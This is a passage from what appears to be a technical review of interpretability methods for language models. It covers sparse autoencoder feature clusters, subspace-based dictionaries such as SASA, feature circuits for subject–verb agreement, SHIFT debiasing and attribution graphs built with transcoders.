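A more basic problem is that features can pass the test near the corners even when the model never mixes states. Suppose three states are equally common, each has its own feature, and only one feature fires at a time. Let the log-probability of some token be −1, −3 and −5 in the three states. The barycentric coordinates identify the state, so they predict the log-probability perfectly. A single feature can only separate one state from the other two, so its R² is at most 0.75. The coordinates therefore predict better than any single feature, even though the model is always certain of the state.

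The interior version is more informative, because points there should be mixtures. But the coordinates combine several features through a nonlinear encoder, and almost any useful combination can beat a single feature. A stricter test would compare the coordinates with the best pair of features, since a position in a triangle also takes two numbers to specify, or with all the features in the cluster together. Levinson raises a similar concern about 512_181, which has the strongest results but no clear meaning. Its 26 features may reflect several overlapping distinctions rather than one mixture.

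Tiling does not rule out a real mixture either. In the toy model, the transformer represented the belief, but the SAE still tiled it, with individual features in the best-recovered cluster firing in different parts of the true belief triangle.

### Steering towards a corner

Levinson then tested whether pushing an activation towards a corner makes the model write the matching kind of text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed labels for the corners from examples, and Qwen 2.5 72B tried to recognise the labelled kinds of text in new examples. A cluster qualified for steering only if Qwen met a minimal standard on at least two of its corners. Eight real clusters qualified, but four of the five that had passed the barycentric test did not.

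For the clusters tested, Levinson added a direction from AANet's decoder to the residual stream, and Qwen judged whether the continuation matched the target label. The score is the average share of continuations that matched, at the best combination of steering strength and duration. Real clusters scored from 0.118 to 0.419 and null clusters from 0.150 to 0.358, so a positive score alone does little to distinguish real clusters from null ones.

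Cluster 768_596 has the highest score and is the only cluster that did well on both tests. It was also the only one that had passed the barycentric test and could be steered at all. It scored 0.06 higher than the best null cluster, and with eight real clusters and three null ones, a real cluster would come first by chance 73% of the time.

Its proposed corners are the third, first and second person, but the second-person corner could not be identified. Qwen's accuracy on text near that corner was only 0.069, although 78% of all near-corner examples came from there. Levinson calls it a phantom vertex and suggests it represents a common default state. Steering worked mainly between the other two corners, with scores of 0.67 and 0.43 in the two directions. This leaves a line between two identifiable points, a shape Levinson had excluded at the start because it looks like an ordinary feature.

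The individual features also suggest tiling. At each corner, a single feature supplies at least 97% of the cluster's activity. Automatic descriptions link these three features to code, charitable donations and conversational phrases, which do not obviously correspond to grammatical persons. In the interior, where a mixture should matter most, the coordinates had an R² of about zero, compared with 0.09 for the best feature. We would expect this pattern from three features that rarely fire together.

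### Beliefs about known quantities

Levinson concludes that confirming a belief triangle would require text whose hidden states are known. Some experiments come closer to this, though not all of them suggest triangles. *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The model learned to predict the distribution, and its activations for different means lay along a curve. Steering the activations in a straight line from a mean of 300 towards 700 made the predicted numbers too spread out, while steering along the curve largely avoided this. A mean can take a continuous range of values, so there is no small set of exclusive states to form the corners.

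In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a model rated how happy, sad or frightening a story was after each sentence. Linear probes could predict these ratings from the model's activations on the story alone, and steering changed the ratings. This shows that a model tracks such judgements in ordinary prose. However, the ratings need not form a simplex, because a story can be both sad and frightening.

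Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, created a hidden variable with known values by steering Gemma 2 2B along one of eight unrelated SAE directions while it generated ordinary-looking text. The directions were arranged in a ring. After each token, the direction stayed the same with probability 0.95 or switched to one of its two neighbours. An ideal reader with access to the steered model could calculate the exact probability of each direction at every token.

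Jerpelea then trained a new transformer with 110 million parameters on this text alone. A linear readout of its activations matched the ideal probabilities with an R² of 0.49. It picked the right direction 58% of the time, compared with 76% for the ideal reader. Most of this fit came from recognising the current direction in the text. A control model trained on text where the steering could jump to any other direction reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. The difference between the two models disappeared on text before the first switch, where knowing the order of the ring can't help.

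Jerpelea also examined how the eight states were arranged, a separate question from how the model stores its probabilities for them. The average activations for the eight states formed a ring in the right order, but this was partly an artefact. Just after a switch, activations may still contain traces of the previous state. Because that state is always a neighbour, these traces pull neighbouring averages together.

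Using only text before the first switch removed the problem, and the ring disappeared from the two leading principal components. Jerpelea could still fit a ring in another plane, where it explained 38% of the variance between the averages. The true order fitted better than the other 2,519 possible orders, which was not the case in either control model. Jerpelea did not intervene on the ring, so it is unknown whether the model uses it to predict the next state.

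## Dictionaries whose units are subspaces

Engels, Bhalla and Levinson started from ordinary SAEs and searched for features that belong together. One can instead build the groups into the dictionary, so that each unit is a subspace spanned by several directions. The benefit depends on how much an ordinary SAE loses by describing a multi-dimensional concept with single directions.

### What it costs to tile a circle

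Suppose an SAE has N evenly spaced directions in the plane of a circle and can use only one at a time. Every point on the circle is within an angle of π/N of the nearest direction. The distance from the point to the closest multiple of that direction is the point's length times the sine of the angle between them, so the largest squared error is sin²(π/N) times the point's squared length.

| Units in the plane | Worst relative squared error |
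|---|---|
| 8 single directions | 14.6% |
| 16 single directions | 3.8% |
| 32 single directions | 1.0% |
| One two-dimensional unit | 0% |

Doubling the number of directions divides the error by about four, so a circle is fairly cheap to tile. Concepts with more dimensions can be far more expensive. Dalili and Mahdavi considered a concept that spans d dimensions and an SAE that may use at most k directions at once. If the activations have length t and every reconstruction must come within a distance ε, the number of directions must be at least

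N ≥ C·(t/ε)^((d−k)/k)

where C does not depend on ε. The proof compares areas on a sphere. There are roughly Nᵏ ways to choose k directions out of N, and the points within ε of any one choice's span make up a share of the sphere proportional to (ε/t)^(d−k). For these shares to add up to a fixed area, Nᵏ must grow like (t/ε)^(d−k).

In six dimensions, with an error of a tenth of the vector's length (1% in squared terms), the bound is 100,000 times C for one active direction, 100 times its own constant for two, and 10 times its own constant for three. With six active directions, a dictionary of six is enough for perfect reconstruction.

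The bound holds only if k is smaller than d and the concept fills a whole patch of the sphere in its subspace. A helix spans three dimensions but is a curve, so the number of directions needed to cover it grows only in proportion to t/ε. If the days of the week are seven separate points, as Gupta and colleagues found, seven directions cover them exactly.

Dalili and Mahdavi extended the bound to activations that contain several concepts and noise, but only for SAEs that use fewer than d features on the entire activation. An SAE with 120 active features meets that condition only for a concept with more than 120 dimensions.

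Their experiment on synthetic data shows how much the number of active features matters. Each activation combined four concepts with between 1 and 16 dimensions. A TopK SAE with 64 active features used about 8 features for each four-dimensional concept and 32 for each sixteen-dimensional one. That is two per dimension, as expected if each axis needs one feature for each sign. With only 32 active features, the four-dimensional concepts still took 8 features each, but the sixteen-dimensional ones took 647, and the SAE explained only 47% of their variance.

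### Why training may add directions anyway

An SAE with a large enough budget could represent the concept's subspace with a single orthogonal basis. Dalili and Mahdavi argue that an L1 penalty discourages this. Suppose the dictionary contains two perpendicular unit vectors, v and w, and the loss is half the squared error plus λ times the sum of the activations' absolute values. For a point between v and w, the penalty makes the optimal activations too low by λ each, which leaves an error of λ(v + w).

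A new direction halfway between them, (v + w)/√2, has a dot product of 1.41λ with the remaining error. Activating it slightly therefore reduces the error term by 1.41λ per unit of activation and raises the penalty by only λ, so the loss falls, even though v and w could already reach every point in the plane. In d dimensions, the dot product is λ√d.

The same holds for any new direction in the subspace that does not lie along a basis vector. If the dictionary contains a spare copy of a basis vector, rotating the copy even slightly lowers the loss, so gradient descent can begin tiling in small steps.

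The argument allows negative activations, so the ReLU does not cause the preference. But it assumes the best possible activations for every input, and Dalili and Mahdavi say it does not establish the same preference for TopK SAEs.

### When common concepts use up the dictionary

A growing dictionary can spend its new features on rare concepts that it has missed or on a finer tiling of common ones. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, the team modelled this as a problem of allocation. If concept i occurs with probability pᵢ and receives nᵢ features, the total loss is

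p₁L(n₁) + p₂L(n₂) + …, with n₁ + n₂ + … = N

They assumed that the probability of the i-th most common concept falls as i^−(1+α) and that the loss on a concept with n features falls as n^−β. Adding a feature to a common manifold that already has n then lowers the loss in proportion to n^−(1+β). Adding a first feature for the i-th concept lowers it in proportion to i^−(1+α).

If α is smaller than β, the number of concepts with at least one feature grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, the gains from tiling decline more slowly than the gains from finding new concepts, and the number of concepts found grows as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, a dictionary a hundred times larger finds only 25 times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features found 3 million concepts.

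Nobody knows either exponent for a real model. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath tried to estimate α from how often features fire in two Gemma Scope dictionaries. Firing rates fell with rank at slopes of −0.57 and −0.74, which they read as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their formula the slope is −(1+α), so these slopes would make α negative, which their model does not allow. They measured a β of about 0.05 in SAEs trained on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions.

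Their best evidence against runaway tiling comes from points whose lengths varied between 0.5 and 2, on which both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs stopped improving at about 2d features. This seems to conflict with Dalili and Mahdavi's argument, which should apply at each length separately.

The encoder may explain the difference. Their argument assumes the best activations for every input, whereas a ReLU feature fires whenever the input's projection onto its direction exceeds a fixed threshold. If that threshold limits the feature to inputs within 22.5 degrees of its direction at input length 1, the feature can fire up to 62.5 degrees away at length 2 and cannot fire at all at length 0.5. A TopK encoder compares features with one another, so it could still tile, but Michaud, Gorton and McGrath did not test one.

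They also searched real dictionaries for features that point in nearly the same direction. In some Gemma Scope dictionaries, 10 to 100 features had a neighbour with a cosine above 0.97. In the one they examined more closely, all of these neighbours were dead. This is good evidence against dense tiling of circles, because with 26 evenly spaced directions in a plane, adjacent ones would already exceed that cosine. In six dimensions, however, thousands of directions can cover a sphere with no two that close, so the search could miss tiling when β is small. They left open whether real SAEs have the problem.

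### Subspace-Aware SAEs

Dalili and Mahdavi's alternative, the Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoder (SASA), divides its features into groups of r. Group k has its own encoder matrix Eₖ and decoder matrix Dₖ, and SASA processes an activation x in three steps:

1. Compute r coordinates for every group, pₖ = Eₖx.
2. Keep the s groups whose coordinate vectors pₖ are longest, and set the others to zero.
3. Add up the contributions Dₖpₖ of the groups that remain.

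Within a group, coordinates can be negative and carry no sparsity penalty, so two are enough for a plane. The length of pₖ measures how strongly the concept is present, and its direction gives the position within the concept, such as the day of the week. The training loss is

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖D₁E₁‖∗ + ‖D₂E₂‖∗ + …)

The matrix DₖEₖ turns an activation into the group's contribution. Its singular values measure how strongly it scales activations along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and its rank is the number of nonzero singular values. The nuclear norm, marked ∗, is the sum of the singular values. Penalising this norm should remove directions that a group hardly needs, so groups of equal width can end up with different ranks.

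Dalili and Mahdavi proved that, for a single concept spread evenly over a sphere and with one active group, every optimal solution uses one group that spans the concept's subspace. If two groups shared the sphere, each would incur the penalty for the same d directions. The proof has not been extended to activations that combine several concepts.

The penalty only partly matches a group's rank to its concept's dimension. On synthetic data with groups of width 10, it lowered the effective rank of groups for one-dimensional concepts from 7.1 to 4.2, while groups for eight-dimensional concepts stayed near 8. A group's rank therefore doesn't directly give the dimension of its concept.

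### Results in GPT-2 and Mistral

Dalili and Mahdavi trained SASA and three kinds of ordinary SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, each with 300 million tokens and 24,576 decoder directions. SASA had 4,096 groups of six directions and kept 20 groups per token, or 120 directions, to match the 120 active features of the others.

The fidelity score in the table is the one used in Jin and colleagues' comparison, expressed as a percentage. The absorption scores measure how much of a concept's signal comes from units other than its main ones, for first letters and for ten families such as weekdays, colours and countries. The explanation score measures how well a written description predicts when a unit fires.

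| SAE | Fidelity | First-letter absorption | Family absorption | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.6% | 21.7% | 52.7% | 86.3% |
| BatchTopK | 99.7% | 25.3% | 55.2% | 87.7% |
| Matryoshka | 99.6% | 37.5% | 46.4% | 88.4% |
| SASA | 98.7% | 11.3% | 23.9% | 83.2% |

SASA roughly halves absorption, but its reconstructions degrade the model's predictions about three times as much. Its advantage on first letters also depends on the settings, since BatchTopK had slightly less absorption with 60 active features (9.1% against SASA's 10.7%). The Matryoshka SAE did worst on first letters, the reverse of what Jin and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B, so rankings on this measure may not hold across models and settings.

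SASA's lead on families held at all three dictionary sizes and every sparsity level tested. However, the family test compares a whole SASA group with single features, so the group can use six directions instead of one.

Another test asked whether the units that detect a family also identify its members. One SASA group predicted the member with 86% accuracy, while BatchTopK, the best of the ordinary SAEs, reached 69% with up to six features. The selection rule favours SASA because it admits only units that fire on at least half of the family's examples. A feature for Monday fires on about a seventh of the weekday examples, so the rule excludes it even though it identifies Monday perfectly. The result shows that a SASA group combines detection and identification in one unit, but it doesn't show that ordinary SAEs lack the information.

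Dalili and Mahdavi also intervened on Mistral 7B with prompts such as "The class meets on Monday. The class meets on". They changed the layer 8 activation on "Monday" and measured the total probability of all weekday names at the end of the prompt. Removing the weekday group's eight-dimensional subspace lowered this probability from 90% to 45%. Removing a random subspace of the same size, or another group's subspace, left it at 88% or more. When they replaced "Monday" with an unrelated noun, adding the group's average weekday vector at twice its normal strength raised the probability from 5% to 80%. Results for months were similar.

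The group therefore affects whether Mistral names a weekday. Both interventions target the weekday family as a whole, and the added vector is a single direction, so neither tests whether position within the group determines which day Mistral names.

SASA also leaves the concept somewhat divided. The team searched Mistral for units that respond to month names and found 77 features in a published SAE and 8 groups in SASA. Two of the 8 groups supplied 67% of the groups' combined activity on month names, and the averages for each month in the dominant group formed a complete ring in calendar order. The two dictionaries differ in size and sparsity as well as design. The published SAE has twice as many directions as SASA and 285 active features per token, compared with 80 active coordinates in SASA.

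### Does one concept stay in one unit?

*Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* points out that training may not gather a concept into a group even when the group has enough room for it. Tests with known shapes support this. Fel and colleagues developed a closely related design for image models, the block-sparse featurizer, whose units are blocks of directions. On synthetic mixtures of curves and surfaces, the best block for each shape explained 93% to 97% of the shape's variance, compared with about 53% for the best unit of a TopK SAE.

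Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested block-sparse featurizers on a harder set of 128 lines and curved shapes. The block-sparse featurizer explained 77% of a shape's variance on average, compared with 36% for single SAE features. Regrouping the SAE's features after training raised this to as much as 65%, so much of the benefit was available without the new architecture. When shapes tended to occur together, however, the blocks still explained 77%, while the best regrouping method fell to 59% because it relied on which features fire together.

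Some shapes were still split between blocks, nearly always two. These two blocks covered almost perpendicular parts of the shape. Changing the number of blocks did not help. Jerpelea and Ananthram reduced the problem with a selection rule that makes overlapping blocks compete, so that the one that wins more often eventually takes over the shape. This raised the share of shapes that one block recovered well from 77% to 90%. In real image models, most concepts were still spread over several blocks, and they had to ablate quite a few blocks together to see an effect.

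### Labels, widths and comparisons

A single feature needs only a description of when it fires, but a subspace unit also needs an account of what different positions within it mean. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) notes that no particular set of axes inside a block has special status, so interpreting the axes one by one doesn't provide that account. One of SASA's groups in GPT-2 fires on days, months, years and seasons, which occupy different regions of its six dimensions. A label such as "time" would be accurate but would omit most of what the group represents. Dalili and Mahdavi often had to inspect groups by hand. Circuit analysis would also become harder, because the direct influence of one six-dimensional group on another is a table of 36 numbers, compared with one number for a pair of single features.

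The best group width also depends on the concept. In a smaller SASA with 30 active coordinates, reducing the width from six to two cut first-letter absorption from 15% to 8% but raised family absorption from 8% to 19%. Reconstruction error alone isn't enough to choose the width, because it favours wide groups. Fel and colleagues instead looked for the shortest overall description of the activations, and found that visual concepts typically had two to four dimensions.

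Jerpelea and Ananthram tried the obvious remedy of mixing block widths and letting training match concepts to widths, but they could not make it work. Three-dimensional blocks tended to be selected because their activations were longer, and correcting for size favored one-dimensional blocks instead. When all blocks had the same width, up to three unrelated one-dimensional features sometimes shared a block.

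Dictionaries also become harder to compare. In GPT-2, SASA had as many directions as the ordinary SAEs but a sixth as many units, both in total and active on each token. Matching the number of units instead would have given SASA six times as many directions. Two training runs can also find the same subspace with different axes, so one has to compare whole subspaces or firing patterns rather than individual coordinates.

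### Other assumptions about geometry

Some designs change how an SAE chooses or combines single directions. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025) introduced the matching-pursuit SAE in *From Flat to Hierarchical*. It assumes a hierarchy in which parent and child directions are perpendicular but siblings may overlap. Its encoder chooses directions one at a time, using a simpler version of the search in Bhalla and colleagues' theorem. After subtracting a parent's contribution, the encoder chooses the next direction based only on what remains.

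On a synthetic tree of 20 concepts with little overlap between siblings, the matching-pursuit SAE was the only SAE tested that recovered both the separation between levels and the similarity among siblings. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but made siblings point away from each other. The matching-pursuit SAE also reconstructed activations from four image models better at the same sparsity. However, it does not treat a circle as one unit, and Costa and colleagues warn that its assumption may be a poor fit for concepts without a hierarchy.

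Bilinear autoencoders replace the linear reading w·x with squares and products. Dooms and Gauderis (2025), in *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders*, showed that one can then find a unit's subspace from its weights alone, without running any text through the model. For two perpendicular unit vectors v and w, a unit can compute

(v·x)² + (w·x)²

which has the same value everywhere on a circle centred on the origin in their plane. One number therefore detects the whole circle, and projecting x onto the plane gives the position. The squares also make x and −x indistinguishable to the unit. It can represent an axis from white shirts to black shirts with one unit where an ordinary SAE needs two, but its activation does not show which end applies.

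Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues (2026), in *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds*, trained such autoencoders on Qwen 3.5, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters. Units that combined several squares reconstructed the model's activations better than units with one. In layer 18, five dimensions captured most of these combined units well. Between autoencoders that differed only in their sparsity penalty, individual units agreed by 15% to 50%, while the space spanned by all the units together agreed by more than 90% at similar sparsity. The units therefore depend partly on the training settings. The team did not test any of the units by intervention.

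*When Trees Are Not Enough* (Shen, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the adaptive graph SAE, which keeps one direction per feature and learns links between features. A feature may have no parent, one parent or several. The parents must all be active on most of the child's tokens, and their combined contribution must resemble the child's. The child must also improve the reconstruction beyond what its parents achieve. Training alternates between choosing parents and adjusting the dictionary to fit them.

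In layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, about 65% of the 30,720 features had no links, 18% had one parent and 5% had several. One feature for appellants in lawsuits has three parents, which fire on expressions about appeals, on forms of the words "appeal" and "appellant", and on terms for the parties to a case. All three parents fired on 91% of the tokens where the child fired, and the child fired on 99% of the tokens where all three parents did.

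About 70% of the sampled links passed three checks on new data, compared with 41% for links added to an ordinary SAE after training. The third check, a blind judgement of whether the features' labels fit the proposed relation, is more informative than the other two, which closely resemble the criteria used in training. Links to several parents passed this check 75% of the time, compared with 58% for the ordinary SAE, and links to one parent passed it 77% of the time, compared with 69%.

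Shen and colleagues require parents to resemble their child, which is nearly the opposite of what Costa and colleagues assume, that parents and child are perpendicular. Cao and colleagues' nearly perpendicular parent–child pairs would fail Shen and colleagues' requirement. Each design can therefore find a hierarchy that the other would reject, and reconstruction error alone does not show which hierarchy the model uses.

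## Subject–verb agreement: a circuit traced through single features

Circuit analysis can start from a model's behavior instead of the geometry of its dictionary. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) looked for the SAE features that produce subject–verb agreement, such as the choice between "is" and "are", in Gemma 2 2B and the much smaller, six-layer Pythia-70M. Their method uses each feature's decoder direction but never compares one direction with another.

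### From two prompts to a graph

Take the prompts "The teacher" and "The teachers". The metric is

m = log P("are") − log P("is")

Both log-probabilities contain the same normalising term, so m is also the difference between the two logits. The indirect effect of a feature is the change in m on "The teacher" when that feature alone takes the value it has on "The teachers":

IE = m(with f set to its value on "The teachers") − m(unchanged)

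This is patching applied to a single feature. Pythia-70M needs 19 SAEs to cover its embeddings and every attention output, MLP output and residual stream layer, and each has 32,768 features. Patching them one at a time would take over 600,000 runs for every token position. Marks and colleagues therefore estimate the effect from the slope of m:

IE ≈ (∂m/∂f) · (f on "The teachers" − f on "The teacher")

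Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every feature at once. Suppose a feature for plural nouns is off on "The teacher" and has an activation of 4 on "The teachers", and the slope is 0.3. The estimated effect is 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, which would multiply the odds of "are" against "is" by about 3.3.

The slope depends on the feature's direction. The feature adds f·d to the activation x, so by the chain rule

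∂m/∂f = g · d

where g is the gradient of m with respect to x. A feature therefore gets a large score if its decoder direction lines up with g and its activation differs between the two prompts. A straight-line estimate comes out too low for the first MLP and the early residual stream, so Marks and colleagues average the slope over ten points between the two prompts' values, a method called integrated gradients.

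They also keep the part of each activation that the SAE misses. This error term is a separate node at each SAE and token position, so the features and errors together reproduce the original model exactly. An error node can have a large effect, but nobody can interpret it directly.

Next, they average each node's effect over many prompt pairs built on the same template and keep the nodes whose average exceeds a threshold in size. They estimate the edge from feature i to a later feature j in a similar way:

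edge ≈ (∂m/∂fⱼ) · (∂fⱼ/∂fᵢ) · (change in fᵢ)

The middle derivative holds all nodes between i and j constant, so the edge measures only direct influence. A second threshold removes weak edges.

### How much the features explain

To test a circuit C, Marks and colleagues set every node outside it to its average value and measure

faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where M is the full model and ∅ is the model with every node set to its average. On prompts they had not used to find the circuits, about 100 nodes explained most of Pythia's performance and about 500 explained most of Gemma's. With neurons as the nodes, explaining half took about 1,500 in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma.

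They also tested completeness by removing the circuit. If the circuit contains everything relevant, the rest of the model should fail at the task. Removing a few feature nodes eliminated the models' performance, whereas the same effect required removing hundreds of neurons in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

The comparison favours features partly because each error node counts as one node, even though it has as many dimensions as the activation it belongs to. The feature circuits performed far worse without the residual stream's error nodes, while removing only the attention and MLP error nodes hurt performance less. The tests also leave out the first third of each circuit, because early nodes often respond to particular words and the test prompts use different words.

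The neuron baseline is weak too. Marks and colleagues use "neuron" for any single coordinate of an activation, including coordinates of the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that residual stream coordinates have no special status, so a meaningful direction will usually involve many of them. The result also depends on the method used to estimate effects. *RelP* (2025) repeated the experiment with another approximation, relevance patching, and found more faithful neuron circuits than integrated gradients had. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that neurons also give small circuits.

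However, features are easier to interpret than neurons. Machine learning researchers rated the interpretability of the features with the largest effects on agreement in Pythia at 62 out of 100, compared with 30 for the corresponding neurons.

### Agreement across a relative clause

After "The girls that the teacher sees", the next verb must agree with "girls", not the nearer noun, "teacher". To get circuits small enough to label by hand, Marks and colleagues raised the threshold until 86 nodes remained in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. These small circuits have a faithfulness of 0.21, so they describe about a fifth of the behaviour.

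In both models, early features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, and later ones promote verbs of the matching form. Other features detect the start and end of the relative clause, and at its end attention brings in the subject's number. Gemma also has features that track number across a whole noun phrase. One at layer 12 fires throughout a phrase with a plural head noun but not on a singular phrase inside it. The circuits for prepositional phrases, as in "The secretaries near the cars", share over 85% of their features with the relative-clause circuits.

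The exact nodes and edges of an agreement circuit may matter less than the steps it carries out. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted 75 agreement circuits from five models, using prompts whose nouns varied in frequency. The circuits differed in structure but largely worked on each other's prompts. They kept an average of 89.5% to 93.8% of the model's accuracy, depending on the model. Circuits can also change during training without any obvious change in behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) found that Pythia-1B learns agreement in the first 2% of training with a diffuse circuit, which keeps getting sparser even though the model is already good at the task.

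### Removing features from a classifier

If people can tell what the features in a circuit do, they can decide which ones the model should not use. Marks and colleagues tested this with a method called SHIFT. They trained classifiers on the activations of Pythia and Gemma to tell biographies of professors from biographies of nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a classifier could succeed by detecting gender alone.

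They traced a circuit for each classifier, read examples of where each feature fires, and judged whether the feature was relevant to profession. They removed the features they judged irrelevant, which were 55 of the 67 in Pythia's circuit and 43 of the 46 in Gemma's. They then tested the classifiers on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, an accuracy of 50% for gender means the classifier's answers no longer depend on gender.

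| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 95.0% | 52.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3% | 60.1% | 90.2% | 50.1% |
| Neurons removed | 75.5% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 84.3% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 95.0% | 50.6% |

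The retraining used only the original, biased data, yet both classifiers then performed about as well as ones trained on balanced data. Removing the same number of random features had almost no effect. For the neuron row, Marks and colleagues used the balanced data to find the neurons most responsible for the gender bias. The result was still much worse than SHIFT's, even though SHIFT did not have this advantage.

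The concept bottleneck, a simpler method, classifies each biography only by its similarity to 20 words about the two professions. In Gemma, it came within five points of retrained SHIFT. SHIFT needs no such list, but someone still has to recognise the unwanted features. That was easy here because many of them fire on pronouns and names, but it may be much harder when the unwanted signal is less familiar.

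### Attribution graphs

Tracing edges between SAE features is difficult when an MLP lies between them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that an SAE feature is typically a combination of many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so one feature's influence on another changes with the input. They instead used a transcoder, a sparse network that predicts an MLP's output from its input, so that its features replace the neurons.

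Ameisen and colleagues build their attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders. Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When they replaced the MLPs of an 18-layer model with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same in half of the cases tested.

To build a graph for one prompt, they add the remaining errors back as fixed nodes. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalisation layers' scaling factors at their values on that prompt. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear, and the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. The full graph can have millions of edges. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

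Marks and colleagues build their circuits by averaging over many pairs of prompts and keeping only what differs between the two prompts in each pair. An attribution graph covers one prompt, with no second prompt for comparison, so it also includes features that would be the same for "The teacher" and "The teachers".

Because attention is frozen, a graph for "The girls that the teacher sees" could show plural information moving from "girls" to the last word, but not why attention selected "girls" over "teacher". Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that attention selected that word because it followed "Aunt".

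They also group features by hand into "supernodes". In the prompt about the "National Digital Analytics Group", three features fire on "Digital" in different contexts. Only the initial D matters for the abbreviation, so they treat the three as one. They tried clustering features automatically, by decoder direction or by their edges, but no method produced all the groups they needed. In practice, this limits the use of geometry to simplify circuits, because the useful grouping depends on the prompt. In a text about electronics, the same three features might belong with others for computers.

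Over 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature in the original model. But direct edges are a weak test because, with attention frozen, changing a feature almost automatically changes the features it feeds. Effects two or more steps away are more informative.

### From directions to edges

The same linearity connects the graph to the geometry of the features. Suppose feature i fires at fᵢ and has decoder direction dᵢ. It adds the vector fᵢdᵢ to the residual stream. The residual stream and the frozen attention heads carry this vector to a later feature j, which amounts to multiplying it by a fixed matrix A. Feature j then takes the dot product with its encoder direction eⱼ, so the edge is

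fᵢ · (eⱼᵀ A dᵢ)

The part in brackets is the weight. If attention plays no role, A is the identity matrix and the weight is the dot product of eⱼ and dᵢ. A cross-layer feature has several decoder directions, one for each layer it writes to, and their contributions add up.

Features with similar decoder directions therefore have similar edges, but the directions must be very close to guarantee that the edges are close too. Two unit vectors with a cosine of 0.9 differ by a vector of length √(2 − 1.8) ≈ 0.45, so their weights to the same later feature can differ by up to 0.45 times the length of Aᵀeⱼ, which is enough to give them opposite signs.

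Subject–verb agreement is a plausible example of a circuit that depends on a small difference between similar features. Suppose a plural-noun feature has the direction 0.975n + 0.224p and a singular-noun feature has the direction 0.975n − 0.224p, where n and p are orthogonal unit vectors for "noun" and "plural". The two features have a cosine similarity of 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9, so almost any clustering method would group them together. A verb feature that reads only p, the small component that separates them, would receive 0.224 from the plural feature and −0.224 from the singular one.

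Features that point in different directions can also have the same effect on a later feature. If two decoder directions are perpendicular and the later feature's encoder points halfway between them, each connects to it with a weight of 0.71.

For groups that share a plane, geometry can greatly simplify the circuit. Suppose ten features have decoder directions in one plane and feed ten features whose encoder directions lie in another. Then dᵢ = Bpᵢ and eⱼ = Cqⱼ, where the two columns of B and of C span the planes, and pᵢ and qⱼ are pairs of coordinates. The weight becomes

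qⱼᵀ (CᵀAB) pᵢ

The matrix in brackets is two by two, so its four numbers determine the weights of all 100 edges once we know where each feature lies in its plane. If both groups are evenly spaced around a circle and the matrix is a rotation by 36 degrees, each feature most strongly drives the next one around the circle. A circuit diagram would show 50 positive and 50 negative edges, and it would be hard to see that together they perform one rotation.

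This simplification applies to any two groups of coplanar features, whether or not either plane represents a single concept. It describes only the input to the later features, whose thresholds then determine which of them fire.

Feature directions alone can also give edges that the model never uses, because any two features have some dot product, even if they never fire on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest weights for a feature that promotes names of games connected it to features with no clear relation to games. In a larger sample, even among the top one in a million positive weights, a significant share linked features that never fired together in about 150 million tokens.

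To remove such interference, they multiply each weight V by a measure of how strongly the two features fire together:

V · E[fᵢfⱼ] / E[fⱼ]

With this correction, many more of the top connections made sense. But the correction can rank a tiny weight highly if the two features often fire together. It also misses inhibition, because a feature that always prevents another from firing never fires alongside it.

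### What splitting and absorption do to a circuit

Feature splitting can cause an important part of a circuit to be left out. Suppose a feature for plural nouns has an average effect of 1 across the prompts. If a larger dictionary replaces it with twelve features that each cover a twelfth of the nouns, each has an average effect of about 0.083. All twelve fall below a threshold of 0.1, the value Marks and colleagues used for Pythia's relative-clause circuit, although their combined effect is still 1. If a downstream feature also splits into twelve, the single edge between the two original features becomes up to 144 edges.

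Ameisen and colleagues saw this in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during" and found no feature that fires on all of them. The features became more specific as the transcoder grew.

The same concept can also appear as a separate node in every layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders trained on one layer at a time produced a path of seven Copenhagen features, each feeding the next. The cross-layer transcoder replaced them with features in the first layer. This made the graph much simpler but hid a chain in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforced each other, a process that may also occur in the original model.

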